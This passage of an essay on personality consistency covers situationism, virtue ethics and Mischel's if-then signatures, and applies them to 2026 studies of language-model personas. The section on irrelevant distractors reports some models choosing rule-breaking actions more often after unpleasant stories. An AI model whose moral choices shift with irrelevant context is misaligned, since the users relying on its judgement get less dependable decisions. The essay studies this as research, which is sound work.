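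The range of situations is also narrower than the 12 kinds of task suggest. One benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, supplied 51 per cent of the runs, and Zhao and colleagues sorted its exercises into six of the 12 kinds. Its science and security exercises, for example, both have the agent type commands into a terminal. Some of the consistency across tasks may therefore come from the shared benchmark. The correlation for a pair of tasks could also be based on as few as four models, which makes individual correlations very noisy, though averaging over pairs reduces the noise.

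Nearly all of the tasks in the study were work tasks. It supports the claim that models differ in how they phrase things and how often they state a plan, and that these differences carry over from one type of task to another. It provides little evidence on whether a model that is careful with code is also careful to tell the truth, or whether it gives in to an angry customer as readily as to a flattering one. Hartshorne and May had asked similar questions about children.

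The scores also don't measure how far instructions can move a model, because the researchers subtracted each harness's average effect before making any comparisons. GPT-5.1 was the least planful of the 80 models, but a company may be able to get it to state a plan at every step just by instructing it to.

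## Situationism about moral character

In the late 1990s the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris brought the psychologists' dispute about consistency into ethics. They criticized virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from what a good person is like rather than from duties or consequences. Virtues such as honesty, courage and compassion are personality traits, so doubts about broad traits apply to them too.

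Doris (1998) argued in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* that people typically lack character, and he expanded the case in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. Harman was blunter in the abstract of his 1999 paper *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology*, available on PhilArchive, where he denied that there is any evidence for character traits in the relevant sense and blamed belief in them for "much evil".

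### From fickle behaviour to missing virtues

The argument has four steps:

1. A virtue is a broad and reliable trait. A compassionate person helps people in need in all sorts of circumstances, including inconvenient ones.
2. If most people had such traits, experimenters who made small changes to the circumstances would find most people doing the right thing anyway.
3. Experimenters find instead that small changes often decide whether people help.
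4. Most people therefore don't have virtues in this sense.

The first step comes from Aristotle, who called good character "firm and unchangeable" and thought that good people never behave viciously. Christian Miller, a participant in the debate, points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) that the conclusion is limited. Doris accepts that a few people may be virtuous, and both he and Harman allow that people may act consistently in one kind of situation. They deny that most people's good behaviour carries over to other kinds of situation. Hartshorne and May had made a similar claim about children's honesty.

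A virtue has to meet a higher standard than an ordinary trait. Suppose Ana is more likely than Ben to help a stranger when both are in a hurry, but neither of them usually stops. Helpfulness is then a trait in the relative sense psychologists use, but Ana isn't compassionate in Aristotle's sense. An experiment can therefore be evidence that people lack virtues without bearing on the correlations of 0.30 that Mischel discussed.

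### A dime, a late appointment and an order

In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin published an experiment in which some people using a public telephone found a dime in the coin-return slot. As each caller left the booth, a woman working with the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Doris reports that 14 of the 16 callers who found a dime helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who didn't find one.

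The experimenters saw each caller only once, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference between 88 and 4 per cent means that at least 84 per cent of callers would have helped after finding a dime but not without one.

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) based their experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials pass an injured man and an outcast stops to help him. Students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in questionnaires about their religiosity. At a second session, an assistant sent each student to the building next door to give a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs for seminary students. The assistant told some students they were late, some that the people next door were ready, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway,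 who coughed twice and groaned.

The man was working with the experimenters but didn't know what the assistant had told each student. He scored the students' behaviour from 0, for failing to notice that he might need help, to 5, for refusing to leave him or taking him somewhere for help. Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 helped in some way. According to a summary of the study, *Darley & Batson (1973)*, 63 per cent of the unhurried students helped, as did 45 per cent of the middle group and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. These rates imply groups of 8, 22 and 10 students, so the 10 per cent represents one student.

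The students' religiosity didn't predict whether they helped, although it was related to the kind of help they gave. The topic of the talk made no significant difference either. People often remember this detail, but the sample was too small to show that the parable had no effect. With about 20 students per topic, even a true difference of 25 percentage points would probably have failed to reach significance.

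In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed they were testing another volunteer's memory, and the experimenter told them to give a stronger shock after each wrong answer. In the version that philosophers usually discuss, the volunteer was screaming and demanding to be let out by the time the shocks reached 270 volts. Eighty per cent of participants went at least that far, and 65 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When Milgram described the procedure to other people, they predicted on average that they would stop at around 150 volts, and nobody expected to go beyond 300.

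Milgram's result has held up best. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure, stopping everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found that 70 per cent were prepared to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version. Isen and Levin's result has held up worst, and Miller reports problems replicating it, though he adds that many other studies have found that mood affects helping. The difference between Darley and Batson's two extreme groups depends on 6 helpers among 18 students, so its direction is more credible than its size.

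This is a problem for the third step of the argument. The dime experiment tests a trivial circumstance, but it is the least reliable of the three. Milgram's is more reliable, but it put subjects under strong pressure from an authority who insisted that they continue. Kupperman's *The Indispensability of Character* (2001) notes that Harman relies mainly on Milgram. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that strong social pressure can overcome most people's decency than for the claim that almost anything can.

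Harman also argues from what social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining acts by character and overlooking the situation. This argument depends less on any one experiment. If we would see character traits whether or not they existed, our impression that they exist isn't good evidence that they do. In *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, Clarke replies that there are good reasons to doubt that the effects found in experiments are common in everyday judgements of people.

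Harman (2009) later stated his conclusion more cautiously in *Skepticism about Character Traits*. He doesn't think social psychology demonstrates that there are no character traits, only that it should make us less confident that they obviously exist. He compares people who believe in traits because of personal experience with psychotherapists who trust their own methods for the same reason. This is a fair warning about casual impressions, but a weaker objection to averages over many recorded acts, such as those Epstein used.

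### Doris's narrow traits

Doris proposes that people have "local" traits, which are stable over time but tied to a particular kind of situation. For example, someone may reliably help with dropped papers after finding a dime and reliably walk past without one. He therefore doesn't think that behaviour is random or that individuals are all alike. A person's character is a collection of many local traits, some good and some bad. A list of them would help predict what that person will do, but they wouldn't amount to a general trait such as compassion or honesty.

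The idea of local traits fits Mischel and Peake's students, who reliably did the reading and left their rooms messy. The dime experiment is no evidence for local traits, because showing that any caller had a stable habit would require repeated observations of the same callers. Doris gives no general rule for how narrow a situation should be. A trait that covers only one shopping centre and one sort of dropped folder can't predict anything new, but a trait that covers all minor favours to strangers starts to look like an ordinary trait.

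Doris draws practical advice from his view. Suppose a colleague you have long flirted with invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. People who trust their own character may accept, confident that they will stay faithful. The people who predicted that they would disobey Milgram's experimenter had the same sort of confidence. Doris thinks they should decline the invitation, because avoiding the dinner is easier than resisting temptation after some wine. Harman similarly thinks society should put less effort into building character and more into arranging institutions so that people don't end up in situations where they will act badly.

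### Replies from defenders of character

Defenders of virtue ethics most often reply that virtue is rare. Plato and Aristotle never thought most people were good, and Michael DePaul suggests that the experimental results are roughly what Plato would have predicted. The caller who helped without finding a dime and the hurried seminarian who stopped may be the kind of people the theory describes, and experiments on ordinary people can't rule this out.

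Doris accepts that experiments can't rule out virtues that very few people have, but he thinks that defending virtue ethics this way makes it much less attractive. Aristotle said that he studied excellence in order to become good, and his modern followers use virtues to explain behaviour and guide moral education. A trait that hardly anyone has can't explain much of what people do. The philosopher Lawrence Blum holds that reflecting on exemplary people can improve us even if we never equal them. Perhaps it can, but this claim about the effects of admiring virtue would need its own evidence. If virtue is so rare, then most people whose friends call them compassionate don't have the virtue of compassion, which is the point that matters most for the study of personality.

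Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that the experiments test a crude idea of character. On her account, a virtue is a disposition to judge, feel and act appropriately, and it requires practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. A virtuous person acts consistently with their own values and goals, even if their actions look inconsistent to an observer. A seminarian who hurried past the man in the doorway may have decided that he had a duty to the people waiting for him to arrive on time. Other philosophers similarly suggest that Milgram's participants had compassion, but that another virtue, such as obedience, outweighed it.

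Kamtekar is right that a single outward act can be a poor guide to someone's character. But her account does little to explain the dime experiment, since nobody thinks that finding a dime is a good reason to pick up a stranger's papers. Doris adds that perception and judgement may be no steadier than action, because some of the hurried seminarians apparently failed to notice that the man needed help. Kamtekar's theory may also become untestable, since people can usually find a value that fits what they did. She avoids this as long as she requires virtuous people to act well reasonably often, but then experiments on how people act are relevant after all.

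Gopal Sreenivasan, another critic of the situationists, argues that if an experimenter regards a situation as a test of compassion but the participant doesn't, the participant's failure to help doesn't show a lack of compassion. Darley and Batson deliberately made their victim ambiguous, so that he might have been ill, drunk or dangerous. A student who thought he was dangerous faced a different decision from one who thought he was ill.

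Researchers who use this objection need evidence of what participants thought was happening. Darley and Batson collected some by asking students afterwards when they had last seen someone who seemed to need help. This helped distinguish students who hadn't noticed a need from those who had noticed and walked on. However, noticing distress is arguably part of compassion, so a person who stops noticing it whenever time is short is less reliably compassionate, even if they don't deliberately neglect anyone. The objection is also weaker for Milgram's experiment, because the screams were hard to misread.

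Miller proposes that most people have mixed traits, which are broad but neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. A mixed trait could include concern for others and a strong fear of embarrassment. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think this fear explains many of the findings on bystanders. In a 1969 experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

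Observations outside the laboratory also suggest a mixture. Philpot and colleagues examined 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of cases. But on average, fewer than 4 of the about 16 bystanders at each incident intervened.

Miller's proposal fits these results better than the other replies because the same lasting dispositions can explain why people help in one situation and not in another. But a combination of concern and fear can explain any result after the fact, so the proposal is informative only if it makes predictions, for example that a passive stranger will most discourage the people who are most afraid of embarrassment from helping.

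### Irrelevant stories before moral questions

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, adapted the situationists' approach to language models. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One pleasant text describes a quiet Saturday breakfast, one neutral text describes brushing out an elaborate hairdo, and one unpleasant text describes a foul-smelling drunk who grabs "you" by the sleeve at a railway station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty.

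In the main test, each prompt contained a text, then the word "Later", then a moral scenario with two possible actions. The model had to choose A or B. The right choice was clear in 687 scenarios, such as one about whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run driver. Shaw and colleagues calculated the probability the model gave to the action that followed a common moral rule, as a percentage of the total probability it gave to both actions.

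| Model | No text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise that distractors can shift judgements by over 30 per cent. The figure comes from Llama, whose score fell by 29.7 percentage points, or 31 per cent of its original value. But a neutral text alone lowered it by 20.5 points, so most of the fall came from adding any text at all. Qwen3 is a better example of sensitivity to unpleasantness, because its score was 12.7 points lower after an unpleasant text than after a neutral one.

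The score of GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, moved by about one point. This small change raised the probability of the rule-breaking action from 0.18 to 1.25 per cent, which could matter in a system that makes millions of decisions. Unpleasant images also lowered scores in the clear scenarios, but by less than unpleasant texts did. Gemma's score fell by 1.1 points after an unpleasant image, compared with 1.7 after an unpleasant text, and the score of a version of Qwen3 that accepts images fell by only 0.4 points.

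The models also judged other people's behaviour. Qwen3 gave the answer "It's wrong" an average probability of 33 per cent after an unpleasant text and 17 per cent after a neutral one. GPT-4.1 showed no such pattern and was slightly more likely to give that answer after a neutral text.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering reduced the effect in the clear cases. In one reasoning text, it treated an earlier bad experience with a roommate as a clue to what the user might do. Sreenivasan's objection applies here too. The prompt tells a story about "you" and then asks what "you" would do, so a model may be predicting what a character in a bad mood would do next rather than giving moral advice, and the story is relevant to that prediction.

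In one respect this design is better than the human experiments, because Shaw and colleagues could measure each distractor's effect directly by giving the same model the same scenarios with and without it. Darley and Batson had to compare different students. But Shaw and colleagues recorded a model's preference for one letter over another, whereas Darley and Batson recorded whether a student helped a man in a doorway. The closest human comparison is the survey in which people told Milgram when they would disobey. Their answers were far better than his participants' behaviour, so a model's score of 99.8 per cent without a distractor isn't strong evidence that it would act well as an agent, and a drop in the score doesn't show how much worse it would act.

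Shaw and colleagues conclude that their findings support a situationist model of language models' behaviour, though they caution against attributing human-like character traits to the models. The results for Qwen3 and Llama fit that conclusion better than those for GPT-4.1. All the models received the same stories and scenarios, so the large differences in how much their answers changed must come from the models themselves.

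## Complexity: stable patterns in changing behaviour

Being warm in one situation and cold in another may be typical of a person, even though it seems inconsistent. Mischel spent much of his career after 1968 developing this idea. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, he recalls that most personality psychologists read his 1968 book as an attack on their field (Mischel, 2004). He had meant that researchers were looking for consistency in the wrong places. They averaged out the changes in a person's behaviour to find the personality underneath, and he thought they should study those changes.

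### Equal averages and opposite patterns

Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to people who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. Suppose an observer scores the aggressiveness of two colleagues, Dan and Eva, from 0 to 10.

| | With a junior | With an equal | With the boss | Average |
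|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Eva | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A test that reports only averages gives Dan and Eva the same score, though anyone who had worked under both could tell them apart. For Dan and Eva, the calculation used for Ana and Ben gives an individual variance of zero, because both people average 5, and a situation variance of zero, because every situation averages 5. The total variance is 6, all of it interaction or noise, and the intraclass correlation is zero.

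To find out whether the pattern is more than noise, the observer has to repeat the measurement. Suppose Dan scores 7, 6 and 2 the following month. His scores were 3, 0 and −3 away from his average in the first month and are 2, 1 and −3 away from it in the second, so the two patterns correlate at

(3 × 2 + 0 × 1 + (−3) × (−3)) / √(18 × 14) = 15 / 15.9 ≈ 0.94

where 18 and 14 are the sums of the squared distances in each month. If such patterns were accidents, the correlation would be negative as often as positive, and it would average zero over many people.

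Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, call a pattern that recurs in this way a behavioural signature and describe it with if-then rules, such as "if Dan is with a junior, then he is aggressive" and "if Dan is with the boss, then he is mild". They compare averaging to the study of climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never learn to forecast the weather.

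### The summer camp

In the 1920s Theodore Newcomb looked for extraversion in 51 boys at a summer camp. He collected daily records of their behaviour in 21 situations, including how much each boy talked at meals, and found that their behaviour in different situations had an average correlation of only about 0.14. According to Mischel, the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to become a social psychologist.

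More than half a century after Newcomb looked for constancy in behaviour at a summer camp, Shoda, Mischel and Wright looked for patterns in behaviour at another. The second camp was a treatment programme for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Trained observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression, compliance and whining.

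Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or a woodworking class. But a boy may meet both insults and praise in a dining hall, so his average aggressiveness there doesn't help much to predict what he will do elsewhere. To find the features that mattered to the children, the researchers asked campers and staff to tell them everything about particular children. Their answers included many conditions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions mostly concerned whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers used these distinctions to choose five situations. In the three unpleasant ones, another child teased or threatened the child, an adult warned the child, or an adult excluded the child from an activity for a while. In the two pleasant ones,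 another child approached the child in a friendly way or an adult praised the child.

For each situation, the researchers expressed a child's behaviour relative to the average of all the children. This removed effects that a situation has on everyone, such as the tendency of nearly all children to be more aggressive when teased than when praised. They drew up two profiles for each child from separate sets of occasions and correlated them. The child's overall average doesn't affect this correlation, so only the individual-by-situation part and noise remain. If the children had differed only in how aggressive they were in general, these correlations would have averaged zero.

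| Behaviour | Average stability over all five situations | Over the three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

(The researchers couldn't calculate the missing value because only one child was ever physically aggressive after praise.)

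All the averages in the middle column differ significantly from zero, but those for whining and prosocial talk in the last column do not. The results are therefore good evidence of signatures for aggression and compliance, but weak evidence for friendliness. Even the value of 0.47 is only moderate, though each profile used only part of the data. Combining the two sets of occasions would give a profile with a reliability of about 0.64 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

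Results for single children need more caution. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than average when another child approached in a friendly way. This child's two profiles correlated at 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive when other children were friendly, and that child's profiles correlated at 0.49. A correlation over only five situations is very noisy, so a random pattern would reach 0.49 about one time in five. The averages over many children are much more convincing than either example. However, these children were in treatment partly because of their aggression, so their signatures may be unusually pronounced.

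Mischel and Shoda also found a possible reason why people believe in consistent traits. They reanalysed observations of 63 college students, some of whom considered themselves consistently conscientious. These students were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their if-then patterns had an average stability of nearly 0.5, compared with close to zero for the others. People who call themselves consistent may therefore mean that they do the same thing in the same circumstances. Greaner and Penner's finding that people change their answers about their own consistency makes this explanation less secure.

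### From a situation to an act

In 1973 Mischel proposed that psychologists describe people by five things: how they interpret situations, what they expect to happen, what they value, what they are able to do, and the plans and rules by which they control themselves. Mischel and Shoda later added feelings and joined all of these into what they called a cognitive-affective system. Suppose another child walks up to a boy at the camp, smiling, and asks him to play. The system could produce an insult like this:

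1. The boy notices certain features of the situation, such as the smile and the other children watching.
2. He interprets the smile as mockery.
3. He expects that the others will laugh at him if he joins in.
4. He feels ashamed and angry.
5. His goal becomes to avoid looking foolish.
6. He has a ready insult and no practice in asking what the other child meant, so he uses the insult.

The order isn't fixed. A feeling can come before any conscious interpretation and affect it. The act also changes the situation. If the other child walks off and tells his friends, they may really mock the boy next time.

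When an adult warns the same boy, he may see the warning as fair, expect no humiliation and do as he is told. According to the theory, his thoughts and feelings change from one situation to the next, but the connections between them stay much the same. These connections distinguish him from other children and affect how aggressive he is on average, because a boy who sees mockery in many situations will be aggressive more often. The theory can therefore explain both kinds of consistency that Mischel distinguishes, in the overall level of someone's behaviour and in how it varies between situations.

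Mischel reports that computer simulations of such systems produce stable differences of both kinds, which shows that the mechanism could work but not that people have it. He calls the theory a meta-theory, meaning that researchers can use it to decide what kinds of parts to look for but must still discover which ones a particular person has. Until they do, they can explain anything a person does by inventing a suitable interpretation or expectation.

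Once that work is done, the theory can improve on a list of habits. Doris gave no rule for how narrow his local traits should be, whereas Mischel and Shoda group situations by what they mean to the person. This grouping leads to testable predictions. If the boy insults children because he expects ridicule, he should also react badly when a teacher asks him to read aloud, but not when a friend asks him to play and nobody is watching.

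### Fleeson's distributions

William Fleeson, another American psychologist, proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of states. In research of this kind, participants carry a small computer for a few weeks and rate how extraverted or agreeable their current behaviour is several times a day, for example from 1 to 7. Each person's ratings form a distribution with a centre and a spread. In Fleeson's 2001 study, individuals varied widely from one moment to the next, but their averages stayed very stable. Fleeson and Gallagher reached the same conclusion in 2009 after combining the results of such studies, which had more than 800 participants in total.

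*Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* describes a similar result for feelings. Forty-two people reported how they felt on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, or about 84 each. Single responses were rarely consistent, but the averages were highly stable and consistent.

An invented case shows how both findings can be true. Suppose Ana's extraversion averages 5 and Ben's averages 4, and each varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 1.5. Ben will be more extraverted than Ana about 32 per cent of the time if we compare one random moment from each, but less than 0.1 per cent of the time if we compare averages of 50 independent moments.

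The method relies on people's ratings of themselves. Someone who habitually picks high numbers will have a high and stable average whatever they do, so some of the stability may come from how people use the scale. But this doesn't explain the wide variation.

Fleeson and Mischel agree that changes in behaviour are real, not just measurement error, and that people still have stable averages. They also largely agree about causes. In Whole Trait Theory, published in 2015, Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme explain the distribution of a person's states by arguing that goals, beliefs and interpretations determine which state the person is in at a given moment. Mischel's cognitive-affective system includes the same elements.

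They differ over which facts to keep. Dan and Eva both score 2, 5 and 8 in some order, so their distributions are identical. They differ only in which score goes with which situation, and a distribution leaves that out. The explanatory part of Whole Trait Theory can recover it, since Dan presumably has different goals with juniors than with his boss. But a researcher who looked only at the distribution would miss the difference, as would one who looked only at the average.

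### A questionnaire in twelve situations

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models answer Big Five questions differently when their circumstances change. They gave a 60-statement questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, first in a neutral setting and then in 12 imagined situations. Six were places, such as a bar and a workplace, and six were life events, such as getting married and losing a job.

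Yu and colleagues report large changes. On scales with a maximum of 60, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points after an imagined divorce and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained up to 9.3 points of extraversion in a new relationship or marriage. One would expect changes in the same directions from a person.

The size of the changes is uncertain because the paper's text and tables conflict. According to the text, Claude Sonnet 4 reacts to divorce more strongly than GPT-4o-mini, but in the table of average effects, Claude's reaction is the weakest of the four models. Gemini gains as much as 10 points in some places according to the text, but in the table for places, all its changes are close to zero. The claim that models react more strongly than people to life events depends on these figures, so it isn't reliable either.

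The instructions are a more serious problem. The prompt contained instructions for the model to immerse itself in the situation and retake the test, a statement that the place and the event might influence its thoughts, and its earlier scores. A human volunteer given these instructions would guess that the experimenter wanted different answers. The situations, such as sitting in a bar or getting married, are also ones an assistant has never experienced. Mischel and Shoda warn that behaviour will not vary meaningfully between situations whose features are trivial to the individual.

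In a further test, Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to have a high or low level of each trait before the imagined events. Divorce lowered extraversion by 3.28 points in the high versions and raised it by 0.67 in the low ones. Neuroticism fell by 2.65 points in the high versions and rose by up to 6.17 in the low ones. The limits of the scale may explain these differences, which look like if-then patterns that depend on character. For neuroticism, the high version already scored 55 out of 60 and the low version scored 13.5, near the minimum of 12, so neither had much room to become more extreme.

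Repeated runs in the same situation gave fairly similar scores, with the reliability of a single run ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across systems. But the researchers automatically re-ran tests when the answers varied too much, which must have raised these figures. The figures also measure whether a score recurs within one situation, whereas a signature requires the differences between situations to recur.

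### One persona in four conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, studied conversations instead of questionnaire answers. They told a language model to be high or low in one Big Five trait and had it talk to a second agent with no persona. In the four settings, the model answered casual questions, argued with a seller over a refund, decided with a partner which of five artworks to save first from a museum fire, and comforted someone who had failed an exam.

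A language model's ratings of the conversations differed most between high and low personas in the casual chat and the museum task, and less in the refund dispute and the comforting conversation. Han, Kwon and Gratch also counted how often the two agents reached agreement in the tasks that required it.

| Persona | Agreement in the refund dispute | Agreement in the museum task |
|---|---|---|
| High extraversion | 10% | 80% |
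| Low extraversion | 20% | 40% |
| High agreeableness | 20% | 90% |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 70% |
| High neuroticism | 0% | 90% |
| Low neuroticism | 10% | 30% |

The extraverted persona agreed more often than the introverted one in the museum task but less often in the dispute, which resembles the crossing pattern of Dan and Eva. However, every percentage is a multiple of ten, so each persona may have had only ten conversations per task. If so, the difference in the dispute amounts to one conversation.

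Some habits hardly changed with the setting. On a standard word count, agreeable personas scored between 10.3 and 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four settings, and disagreeable ones scored between 4.6 and 4.7. A person who used as many cheerful words in a quarrel about money as in small talk would seem odd. This word use is closer to the unvarying behaviour that Adolphs and Xu compare to a tremor.

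Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the changes as sensible adaptation of the kind that Whole Trait Theory describes, rather than mere inconsistency. They are probably right that the changes were not random, since a refund dispute gives less opportunity to be friendly. But the situation would affect anyone this way. Any pattern beyond that effect belongs to the persona in the prompt, unless other models would play the same persona differently, which the researchers didn't test.

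### Persona neurons

Neurons in a language model are small computing units that are active for some inputs and not others. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked for neurons involved in personality in two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They had each model answer questions under opposite personality prompts, such as one for an extravert and one for an introvert. They counted a neuron as a persona neuron if it was active more than 10 percentage points more often under one prompt than the other. They repeated this for 30 topics.

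Some of the persona neurons involved changed with the topic, and similar topics involved similar neurons. In a simplified map of the neurons' activity, the greatest distance between two topics for the same trait was about the same as the distance between two traits. Wei and colleagues conclude that models have stable situation-behaviour patterns like those Mischel and Shoda found in people.

The model resembles the cognitive-affective system in that different circumstances activate different units. But a topic, like a dining hall, is a situation only in the sense of being a setting. Questions about different topics contain different words, so much of a model's activity would differ between them even if personality played no part. Wei and colleagues also used a statistical method to show that questions on the same topic form a cluster. Some separation was to be expected, because the method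 is given each question's topic and searches for the combinations of neurons that best separate the topics.

The neurons were also ones that responded to a request for a personality, so they may show how a model plays an extravert when the conversation turns to a particular topic, but they are much weaker evidence about its character as an assistant.

### Simulated people who vary too little

Companies and researchers test surveys and advertisements on simulated people before they approach real ones. They usually define each simulated person by a persona that stays the same in every situation. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) compared such personas with 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom had written three posts in different forums. Every post had Big Five scores, and Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users.

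| | Share of variation between individuals |
|---|---|
| Real users | about 1% |
| Fixed persona | 91% |
| Fixed persona, with the forum mentioned | 80% |
| Persona with a changing identity | about 29% |

The figure for real users is corrected for chance, because with only three posts per user, about a third of the variation would appear to lie between users even if they didn't differ.

Simulated people with fixed personas clearly vary too little, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Scores for single posts are noisy, and that noise counts as variation within the user, whereas the simulated people gave ratings directly, often just after the prompt had stated the relevant trait. The 80 per cent figure is also the fairer comparison, because a prompt that doesn't describe the situation gives a persona little reason to change.

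In the last version in the table, software first chose an identity state for each combination of person and forum, and the model then acted out that state. This brought the amount of variation closer to that of real users, with an almost exact match for extraversion. But the simulated people didn't vary in the same way as the particular users they represented. The correlation between simulated and real deviations from what was typical of a user's general type was 0.004, compared with about 0.03 for both fixed versions. The test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so it can't rank the three versions, but none of them reproduced individual signatures to any useful extent.

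Harry and Feng also offer a proof that fixed personas can't do so. They divide a person's response to a situation, beyond the overall effects of person and situation, into two parts:

deviation = what is typical of that type of person + what is peculiar to that person

A simulation's output depends only on the persona, the situation and random sampling. If neither the persona nor the choice of situation carries any information about the peculiar part, the output can't correlate with it, however large the model is. A small correlation becomes possible if either one carries a little information about it.

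The proof holds under its assumptions, but the result depends heavily on them. A fixed description can contain a person's signature, as "Dan bullies juniors and flatters his boss" does. Harry and Feng accept that their assumption fails if someone builds a persona from a person's own behaviour in different contexts. The problem therefore lies in personas that give only general levels or labels, and adding if-then rules to them should help.

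Another of their tests shows how fragile a simulated pattern can be. In a published survey, 829 Black adults in the United States rated advertisements for a clinical trial. Harry and Feng looked at six estimates of how trust in healthcare changed people's response to an advertisement about blood pressure. The fixed persona reproduced the direction of five estimates, but none after the researchers added one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme.

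### A signature or obedience to the prompt

A model that scores higher on neuroticism after being prompted to imagine a divorce may just be following an instruction. A pattern counts as the model's own signature only if it recurs when researchers repeat the situations and differs from the patterns of other models given the same inputs.

The method from the summer camp tests both conditions at once. Researchers could put the same situations to 20 assistants many times, subtract the average behaviour of all 20 in each situation from each assistant's behaviour, and correlate each assistant's profiles from two separate sets of runs. If all the assistants obeyed the prompts in the same way, subtracting the average would remove their shared response and leave only noise, so the correlations would average about zero. A clearly positive average correlation would mean that individual assistants differ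 from the shared response in ways that recur.

Instruction-following could still produce a signature if some models follow instructions more fully than others. Suppose that being told to imagine a divorce always raises one assistant's neuroticism score by 2 points and another's by 18. The second assistant may react strongly to loss in particular, or it may follow all such instructions more fully. Researchers could test this by also telling the assistants to imagine a lottery win. If the second assistant is merely more suggestible, it should react strongly to that too.

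The runs should also vary the wording, because one extra sentence affected the results in Harry and Feng's simulation. The situations should be ones that assistants actually encounter, such as a user pointing out a mistake or insisting on a false claim. To find such situations, researchers could copy the camp study by asking regular users to describe an assistant and noting the conditions they mention.

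None of the four 2026 studies described here meets both conditions. Yu and colleagues came closest in design by repeatedly giving several systems the same situations, but they didn't test whether each system's departures from the shared response recurred. Han, Kwon and Gratch studied prompted personas, as did Wei and colleagues. Harry and Feng used a single model to simulate everyone.

Two studies that weren't designed to find signatures provide better evidence. In Shaw and colleagues' experiment, unpleasant stories changed Qwen3's moral choices much more than neutral ones did, while GPT-4.1's choices hardly changed with either. These results are averages over hundreds of scenarios, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

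The other evidence is the 61 features that Zhao and colleagues found to be stable within a kind of task but not across kinds. If-then signatures would produce this result, because models would keep one order in programming and a different, equally stable order in customer dialogue. But noise in the smallest comparisons could also explain it, as could habits tied to one harness that look like habits tied to one kind of task. Researchers could check by splitting each model's runs in half and comparing its profile across tasks in the two halves, probably without collecting new data.

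## Integrity: whether traits form one organised whole

Suppose an assistant reliably resists pressure from users, states its plans before acting and apologises too much. Each of these habits could be stable and distinctive but unrelated to the others. If so, they wouldn't yet form a personality on Allport's definition. The traits should be related to one another, as should the acts that make up each trait.

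### Three readings of a trait

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, two of the psychologists who established the Big Five, treat a trait as a common cause of different behaviours. In their theory, extraversion is a basic tendency with a largely biological origin. It makes Ana talk at dinner, phone her friends and accept invitations, much as one virus causes both a fever and a rash.

David Buss and Kenneth Craik proposed in 1983 that a trait only summarises a person's past acts. If we call Ana extraverted, we are saying that she has done many extraverted things over some period. Those acts may have many unrelated causes. If they do, they are united by the category observers put them in, and not necessarily by anything in Ana.

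Angélique Cramer and colleagues suggested in 2012 that a trait is a network of habits and feelings that sustain one another. For example, Ana likes people, so she goes to parties, where she makes friends who invite her to more parties. The practice also makes her better at talking to strangers. In their view, "extraversion" is the name of this cluster, not of an underlying cause that produces it.

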